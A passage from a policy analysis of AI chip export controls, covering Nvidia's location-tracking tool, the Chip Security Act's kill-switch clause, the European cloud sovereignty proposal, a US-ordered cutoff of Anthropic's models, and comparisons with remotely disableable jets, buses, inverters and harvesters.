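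Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he benefits if people believe its requirements are practical. His account is still plausible, because by then Nvidia had already released a tool that could indicate which country a chip was in.

Foster's account and the association's statement don't strictly contradict each other. The association represents many chipmakers, some of which may lack the security features in Nvidia's chips, and it was objecting to mechanisms on the chip itself, while Nvidia's tool runs mostly on the server beside the chip. But it was misleading to call location checks in general "untested" three months after Nvidia had announced its own tool. Nvidia did not publicly correct the impression its trade association gave.

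In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia still declined to answer directly and replied that the diversion of controlled American products was insignificant.

Nvidia's position changed within weeks. On 30 November, it listed Fleet Intelligence under the heading "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion" and said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. It would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported the new requirement and the company's plan to appoint a chief compliance officer.

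The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggling. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November but returned by the end of the month. Congress was investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had passed Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia badly needed to show it could police its customers.

### What Huang told the Senate

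In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee on 3 December that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling." He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not discuss disabling chips in the written statement, either to repeat the 2025 denial or to offer Congress a kill switch.

Huang acknowledged in the hearing that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the tool (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This is a significant limit because Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, whose customers then sell or rent the machines to others. Huang said identifying the final users was a real problem because "they're not my customers."

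Inspections have their own limits. In an edited transcript of his Senate testimony, Huang said that Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centres, compared the chips there with its shipping records and found no evidence to support the allegations (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*). But he also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

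Stopping sales did not necessarily stop deliveries either. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. Software that keeps reporting from installed chips could help with both problems, but only if whoever ends up with the chips runs it.

### Has Nvidia contradicted itself?

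Nvidia's conduct on remote disabling is consistent with Reber's post. Fleet Intelligence can't change how a chip works, Nvidia has not announced any feature that can, and no evidence has emerged of a hidden one. Requiring location reports does not contradict rejecting kill switches.

Nvidia has changed its position on tracking. In May 2025 it said that it couldn't track its chips after sale. It later offered customers an optional tool that could help do so, and now requires some of them to use it. The May 2025 claim may have been accurate in the narrow sense that Nvidia had no tracking service running at the time. But if outside experts were right that its chips already had much of what such a service needed, buyers could easily have taken the claim to mean more than it did.

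The new requirement is also hard to reconcile with the principle Reber used to defend Nvidia's own software. In his post, he approved of tools that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". A neocloud in Singapore will know that it is running Fleet Intelligence, but it can no longer decline the tool if it wants Nvidia's chips. Its consent therefore means little, like that of a borrower who must accept the device in a financed car.

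Nvidia has not explained what will happen to a provider that refuses. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to it, and perhaps to withhold updates and repairs. Unlike a kill switch, this would leave the provider's existing chips working for a time, but it would give the provider a strong reason to comply. If the health ministry's chips were in that provider's data hall, the ministry could suffer from a dispute it had no part in.

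### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia's arguments have matched its commercial interests throughout. Its sales in China brought in $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters. When Reber wrote his post, Nvidia had just regained permission to sell the H20 there, and even a rumour of a switch could have ruined those sales. A mandatory switch would have threatened sales in other countries too, since allied governments also dislike depending on someone else's permission.

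By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had much less to lose there. It had more reason to please Washington, whose new licensing rules covered more of its other markets. Requiring Fleet Intelligence might help Nvidia's customers get licences and persuade Congress that harsher rules were unnecessary. Nvidia would lose little if most neoclouds accepted the requirement, and the tool itself is free.

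Huang told the Senate that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." He may believe this, but it would also greatly benefit Nvidia. This commercial interest explains why the company has conceded on location tracking but not on remote disabling. Most honest customers can accept a location check, but an off switch would give all of them a reason to consider another supplier.

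The risks of stolen keys and foreign distrust that Reber described exist whatever Nvidia's commercial motive, but that motive suggests the company's resistance to kill switches could weaken if Washington made them a condition of exporting chips at all. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with a check that the licence is valid before a chip can connect. That would be much closer to what Reber argued against than anything Nvidia has accepted so far.

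## What would US chip-security legislation require?

The Chip Security Act would make American companies show that the AI chips they sell abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden destination. As introduced in May 2025, the bill required a location check on every exported chip and a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. In June 2026 its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, filed a version that accepts site visits in place of location checks. This version neither directs anyone to require a kill switch nor forbids one.

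Congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include a version of the bill in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, and the negotiators had not published the text.

### The smuggling cases

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, though criminal cases provide firmer numbers.

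In February 2025, less than three months before the bill appeared, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. The country's home affairs minister said the case involved servers worth $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors say others in the same network bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to represent customers in the United States or third countries. They took the chips to American warehouses and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

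A much larger case followed in March 2026, a week before the House committee voted on the bill. Prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China. They said a company in South-east Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to get past inspections. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

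At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," as Mollman and Feldman reported.

A location check would probably have exposed the dummy servers, since a replica has no chip to sign a reply. The defendants allegedly defeated a site visit. Neither a location check nor a site visit would have helped much with chips bought in the name of American customers, because the June 2026 text does not apply to chips in the United States, and a smuggler who never declares an export does not trigger the requirement.

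### The 2025 and 2026 texts

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Audits, company statements, timed location checks, or anything else Commerce finds convincing |
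| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Later additions | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require any it finds appropriate |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Commerce is not directed to require them |

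The bill's first text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, called for location checks, followed by a one-year study of further mechanisms. The study had to cover "workload verification", which means checking what kind of work a chip is doing, and methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Secretary of Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanisms that the Secretary found appropriate. These could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary chose. A Secretary who thought that smuggled chips should slow down or stop would therefore have had the power and the duty to make exporters build that in. Legislation of this kind was before Congress when the CAC cited American tracking plans in July 2025.

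The later text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), drops both of those subjects from the study. It also defines a chip security mechanism far more loosely, to include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Periodic "attestations" also count, meaning a company's statements that all its chips are accounted for, not signed reports from the chips themselves. Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

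This flexibility would apply unevenly to the health ministry's chips. For those in its own data centre, Commerce might require auditors' visits or timed location checks. The ministry could vouch for these chips itself only if the Secretary judged it reliable, because the amendment otherwise accepts such statements only from companies with American headquarters and their subsidiaries. Those companies must also certify that they keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. If an American cloud company ran the ministry's other hall, it could probably meet the requirement with paperwork. The amendment thus makes renting from an American operator easier than owning chips, although a government worried about foreign control would want the opposite.

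The main requirement would not apply to chips the ministry already owns as long as they stayed where they are, with the same user. If the ministry lent 2,000 of them to a neighbouring country, the requirement would apply to those 2,000. Both texts would also let Commerce verify the location and ownership of exported chips, without limiting this to future exports, and keep a register of each chip's location and user.

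The change in reporting could matter more to an honest buyer than the longer deadline. The 2025 bill required a licence holder to report a chip only on credible information that something was wrong. Under the amendment, Commerce could demand a report whenever a check did not confirm that all was well, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. A ministry that took its machines offline for security might therefore be listed as a suspected smuggler, although its chips would keep working.

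The amendment makes some allowance for foreign law. Commerce would have to propose how the rules apply in countries that restrict data exports or protect data privacy. It would also have to offer "flexibility" where those laws call for a new approach, but it would not have to exempt anyone.

Commerce also gained more control over how strict the main requirement would be. The committee's March 2026 text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment requires it to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress. A lenient Secretary could recommend little more than the site inspections and monitoring software that Nvidia announced on 30 November.

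### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

One clause of the amendment states that it does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. A separate clause states that the law does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

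Under this clause, the law does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one either.

The omission matters because Commerce could later require what the amendment calls enhancements, which are improvements to the original mechanisms or additional ones. Commerce would assess whether the original mechanisms need improving two years after the law takes effect, and then annually for three years. It could require an enhancement up to two years after the assessment that identified it. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule on the original mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, but Commerce could require new ones as late as the end of 2033, under a different president.

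A chipmaker could reasonably argue that these enhancements can't include an off switch. None of the six listed purposes mentions stopping chips, and the two that deal directly with smuggling cover detecting diverted chips and monitoring the intermediaries. The drafters removed the study of modifying functionality and named kill switches as an example of what the law does not call for. Commerce would also have to examine how each method affects performance and whether it creates new vulnerabilities, and prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

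Commerce's lawyers could answer that the assessments must still cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". Disabling a smuggled chip would prevent such use. Their reading fits the text better because it gives "direct" its normal meaning, but a court might give some weight to the history, which fits the chipmaker's reading better.

A dispute over enhancements might never reach a court in the usual way. The amendment adopts the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American export controls. That law exempts decisions made under it from the normal rules for challenging a federal agency. A company could still argue that the Secretary had acted outside the law altogether, but that is harder to prove. A foreign ministry would have even less chance of being heard.

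Commerce may not need the enhancements, because another clause preserves all the Secretary's other enforcement powers under existing law. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, and exporters have no right to a licence. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, notes that there is "no presumption of approval" for these exports. If a manufacturer could offer chips that carried an expiring permit, BIS could probably refuse to license a particular sale unless the chips had one. The Act would neither create nor remove that power.

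The clause still has some political value. A Secretary who did not want kill switches could tell members of Congress who do that the law doesn't call for them, and Nvidia could tell its customers the same. But the clause covers only what the present Congress is ordering, so it would not protect the health ministry from a later Secretary who wanted to require kill switches. To do that, it would have to forbid such a requirement under this "or any other" law, and even then a later Congress could repeal it.

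### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. On 1 May the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, enough for ten employees at an average of $240,000 a year. The estimate includes nothing for running a network of landmark servers. The office seems to have expected BIS to write rules, process licences and read reports while companies did the checking.

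Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for the 2027 financial year. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than one on its own. Huizenga proposed adding the bill's text to the House version in an amendment dated 28 June. The House passed its NDAA by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's version was stalled.

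Senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) through a package of agreed changes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a 15 July news report reposted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. On 14 July, Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Beijing condemned the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

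According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates thought in November that Congress had become more likely to act after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that suspicion. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

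Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the leaders needed to include all three in the package, which they expected to release within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The requirements therefore depend on the text the negotiators had yet to publish, rather than on either of Huizenga's. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which sounds closer to the June amendment than to the 2025 bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three measures, said that any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which sounds stricter. It was not public whether the kill-switch clause had survived,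 or what verb it used.

Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the defence money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Even with Scott's endorsement, the measures could still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

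### Other ways to cut off foreign users

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two measures travelling with the Chip Security Act, would stop sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. A buyer in one of those countries would then depend on two branches of the American government for its next delivery. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal. It would put no new mechanism in a chip. (The third measure, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.)

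The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. An employee who had watched colleagues set up dummy servers would have had a strong reason to call BIS. For an honest foreign buyer, this is probably the least intrusive of the proposals, since it imposes no requirements on the chips or the data centre.

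The Commerce Department's remote access rule of November 2026 deals with users whom a location check would miss. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips pass the check because they are where they should be. The rule therefore works through the data centre's operator, which can close the customer's account to protect its own supply of chips.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would give companies months of consultation before requiring them even to count their chips. A foreign government that studied only the bill's kill-switch clause would overlook BIS rules, which are a quicker and better-tested way to cut off users.

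### More exports or fewer buyers?

Supporters say that tracking would let the United States export more chips, because regulators could distinguish honest buyers from smugglers' fronts. The logic is sound, as a hypothetical example shows. If BIS expected one in ten buyers in a country to divert chips, and approved sales only where the risk was below 5 percent, it would refuse every buyer there. If checks on a first delivery exposed two-thirds of the fronts, the risk among the remaining buyers would fall to about 3.6 percent, and BIS could approve their next orders. Somebody would have to allow the first delivery despite the higher risk, but it could be small.

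The 2025 bill listed larger and faster shipments to partner countries among its expected benefits, but neither it nor the June amendment guarantees them. The amendment only calls for Commerce to report any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. Buyers would have to accept the legally required checks, but the Secretary would decide whether they got easier exports.

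BIS's record so far gives supporters limited evidence. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for five countries even though Nvidia's monitoring software was already in use. But the software was voluntary, so this isn't a fair test. BIS did exempt many American-owned users from the new requirements, so it will relax controls for buyers it trusts, but it based that trust on ownership, not tracking. Supporters would have a much stronger case if the law gave tracked buyers a comparable exemption.

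Opponents argue that the mechanisms would create new security holes. This argument is persuasive against firmware that accepts outside messages, but weaker against the June text as a whole, which accepts in-person audits. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco describes the purpose as detecting smuggling, which does not require any control over the chip.

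Audits do not remove the security problem. Commerce's register could list the location and user of every exported AI chip, so a spy who copied it would learn where foreign ministries, and perhaps their armed forces, keep their computers. Opponents have focused on the chip, but foreign governments might worry more about the register. The June amendment tells Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it develops enhancements, but sets no specific security standards for the register.

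The commercial objection is that foreign customers will buy their chips elsewhere. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to keep the chip measures out of the defence bill for the industry's sake. Supporters can reply that customers have few alternatives, because few companies can make advanced chips, and that most buyers will tolerate an inspection to get one. China has moved away from Nvidia, but it has also faced outright bans and the remote access rule, so its example does not show how buyers respond to tracking alone.

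The June amendment includes a waiver. The Commerce Department would assess foreign competitors every year, and the Secretary could suspend the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. But the Secretary would also have to find that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Many customers would already have left for foreign suppliers by the time all these conditions were met.

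Rehman argues, by contrast, that the bill is too weak. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes a good practical point about the word "periodic". A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips back for the visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The dummy servers in the New York case suggest that smugglers would go to such trouble. But a health ministry would find surprise inspections hard to accept, since people answering to a foreign government could arrive at its data centre without warning. A timed location check would catch more and disturb the ministry less, but it would need a regular connection to the chips, which a later off switch could use.

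## Do other governments act on the same fear?

Governments in Europe, the Gulf and India also worry about depending on American AI chips and clouds, but none of them has turned away from the chips as China has. When European politicians talk about an American "kill switch", they usually mean an order that makes an American company cut off its foreign customers, like the one the US government issued in June 2026.

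### Europe

Europe has little AI hardware of its own. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, put its share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Three American companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market (Propp, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

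In August 2025, the EU said in a joint statement on the US Department of Commerce website that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. China had summoned Nvidia three weeks earlier, but its accusation doesn't seem to have worried the negotiators.

European attitudes hardened over the following months, mainly because of President Trump's demand for Greenland and American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The Dutch government blocked an American takeover of the company that operates the country's national ID system. It cited the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad.

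On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a larger technology package. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that "keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Her colleague Henna Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that nobody had a kill switch over Europe's critical systems.

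Nine days later, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but Anthropic understood that officials feared a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

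*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the US government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies return to Mythos, then lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. While the restrictions were in place, Britain asked for an exemption, which Washington refused. The EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access, and Brussels opened talks with the White House to get it back, according to *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models from companies that could "flip the switch" overnight.

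The legal scholar Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate kill switch aimed at Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff. To a hospital that loses a service, the motive matters mostly because it helps predict whether the loss will happen again. An order aimed at nobody in particular is not very reassuring, because an ally can't avoid it by behaving well.

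The order stopped models that Anthropic ran for its customers, but it didn't disable any chips in Europe. A health ministry running its own models on its own chips would have been unaffected. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, uses the episode to argue for computing inside a customer's own secured buildings. The firm earns money from securing such buildings, but its argument is sound for this kind of cutoff.

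### What the European proposal would change

The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Level 1 requires a European entity, which can be a subsidiary of an American company, to keep the data on servers in the EU. Level 2 also requires proof that no foreign government can access the data or turn off the service. Level 3 excludes providers under foreign control, and Level 4 applies the same test to the components a provider uses.

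The Commission expects about 70 percent of public data contracts to need only Level 1, so most would have no protection against a cutoff. It puts 20 percent at Level 2, under 10 percent at Level 3 and roughly 1 percent, mainly in defence, at Level 4.

American companies would struggle to meet Level 2. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders that would suspend its European operations and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners. Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can disconnect from outside networks. These measures can slow a cutoff, but *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract.

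Chavez also notes that a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and updates. Its provider would pass the ownership test at Level 3, but Nvidia could still refuse it new firmware. Only Level 4 assesses components directly, and a cloud that runs on Nvidia chips would probably fail it. So for about 99 percent of contracts, the proposal covers who runs the data centre but largely does not address dependence on the chipmaker.

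A public body could also use a provider that falls short if it had "no adequate or reasonable alternative". France's Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health records, shows how much that exception might allow. In 2023 the French data protection authority and the courts accepted that only Microsoft could do the job. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider, so a finding that there is no alternative can change once a local company is able to do the work.

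The proposal does not bind private companies. According to PYMNTS, the June cutoff led to calls for stronger protection for businesses that run critical infrastructure. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were still working on the act in November 2026. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reported that the economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

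### The Gulf and India

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted close American supervision in exchange for chips. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, under what the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* calls "robust US security standards". That November the United States allowed two AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The first advanced chips for the UAE arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

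The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publicise them. Buyers have disclosed some of the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had guaranteed American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment.

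G42 said in February 2026 that it plans to give continuous, verifiable information about where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing, and to track the use of its clusters cryptographically. The chips will sit in a restricted environment with screened staff and constant monitoring, which G42 developed with both governments. G42 wants other countries to copy the arrangement.

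KAUST, a Saudi university, has the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East. The American export licence required controls on AI models, screening of what researchers use the machine for, and rules for handling data. KAUST gave much of this work to a committee that had overseen its research computing since 2009. Alvarez & Marsal, a security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department, monitors the system. Its team also helped design G42's environment while at another firm, so its praise for both projects should be treated with some caution.

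The Gulf buyers agreed to the kind of monitoring that alarmed China. A health ministry that accepted G42's terms would have to tell a foreign government far more than a location check reveals, including who may use its machines and for what. Neither G42 nor Washington has announced a way to stop the chips remotely. Washington could still halt the next shipment, and existing rules let it revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

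In return, American officials said publicly in spring 2026 that the UAE's access to chips was "ironclad" as long as it kept to the security terms. Chavez notes that this promise is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs. Breaking it would still embarrass the US government, which gives the UAE a little more protection than most buyers have.

India has also moved closer to the American supply chain while asking for better terms. Its government AI programme offers researchers and start-ups tens of thousands of subsidised AI chips, most of them from American companies. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models at the G7 summit in June, days after the Anthropic order had made the drawbacks of relying on American technology obvious.

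### Washington and Huawei's chips

A government that wanted to avoid American chips could try Huawei's Ascend line. But on 13 May 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* that using these chips "risks violating" American export controls. GP10 forbids people to deal in goods that they know have been part of an export violation, and BIS considers it likely that Huawei developed or produced the chips in breach of American rules.

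The department's press statement that day was blunter, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets the guidance as covering people who buy, finance or service the chips, including those outside the United States.

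Buyers seem to have noticed. Within days, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project based on Ascend chips and then withdrew the remarks. Huawei has still kept expanding, and in April 2026 its cloud division began offering AI models in nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Indonesia.

BIS's stated objection to Huawei's chips is how Huawei made them, and it did not say it feared China might switch them off. The US government does act on the fear of remote control when it regulates cars. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars Chinese and Russian connection software from new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year, partly because a hostile government might manipulate the cars remotely.

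The Huawei guidance makes it harder for a third country to avoid American suppliers. Buying from Huawei would not remove the worry about hidden switches anyway, as Britain found when it spent a decade examining Huawei's telephone equipment.

### Fighter jets and chipmaking machines

AI chips are a recent example of equipment that a foreign party might disable, and relatively little about them is public. Other machines have a longer record. The useful facts about each are whether anyone could disable it remotely, whether anyone did, who held that power and how the buyer responded.

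In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. European politicians and newspapers began to ask whether Washington could also switch off the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 said there was no kill switch. Officials in Belgium and Switzerland, which had both ordered the jet, said much the same, and no public evidence has contradicted them.

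Even without a remote kill switch, the United States could ground foreign F-35s, though more slowly. Foreign air forces rely on American software and on spare parts from a pool that the United States manages. They also need data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars, most of which are prepared for them by laboratories at an air base in Florida. An air force that lost all this could keep flying for a while, but with fewer working jets each month. The United States has already cut off one ally, though before its jets were delivered. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and withheld the jets Turkey had ordered.

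After the scare, Portugal's defence minister voiced doubts about buying the F-35, Canada began reviewing its order for 88, and Spain ruled the jet out in favour of European models. But Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 more, and Denmark ordered another 16 in October, during its quarrel with Washington over Greenland. No European company yet sells a stealth fighter, which is probably a large part of why Britain and Denmark chose more F-35s.

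ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the ability isn't firmly established, but it is plausible because the machines need constant maintenance and frequent updates. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on continuous contact with suppliers abroad.

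Nobody has used the switch, if it exists, and TSMC has kept buying the machines. TSMC may even welcome the switch, since factories that could be shut down remotely are less worth seizing. It also has no choice, because no other company makes such machines.

### Buses, solar inverters and harvesters

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, carried out one of the few practical tests. It drove two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL, into a mine where the rock blocked outside signals, and examined their connections. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update the software and diagnose faults, which gave it access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

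Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever misused this access. Ruter kept its Chinese buses in service, tightened the security requirements for future purchases and began work on firewalls that would let it inspect signals before they reached the buses. It could also isolate a bus by removing the SIM card. This remedy is much easier than any available to the owner of an AI chip, because a bus still drives without an internet connection.

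In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. The devices might have let someone bypass the firewalls that utilities install. Reuters's two sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and nobody has published the evidence. An undocumented radio can also have an innocent purpose, so the report is weak evidence of a hidden switch.

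The clearer case occurred in November 2024, when inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Owners saw a message that the product was not allowed in their country. Deye had an agreement for the American company Sol-Ark to sell its inverters in the United States, and the geofencing lock seems to have enforced that sales territory. The households that lost their power supply had no say in the commercial dispute.

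Lithuania, which has had poor relations with Beijing for years, passed a law the same month to stop Chinese manufacturers from remotely accessing larger solar, wind and battery installations. Operators can still use Chinese inverters if they cut the manufacturer's connection, so Lithuania gets cheap hardware with less risk.

CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian soldiers had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. It is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. CNN's local contact said the thieves were looking for a way round the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

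The dealer was glad that the lock stopped a thief in Chechnya, but the same mechanism could keep a farmer in Kansas from using his own tractor. American farmers have fought Deere for years over software that limits who can repair their tractors.

### Microsoft's customers

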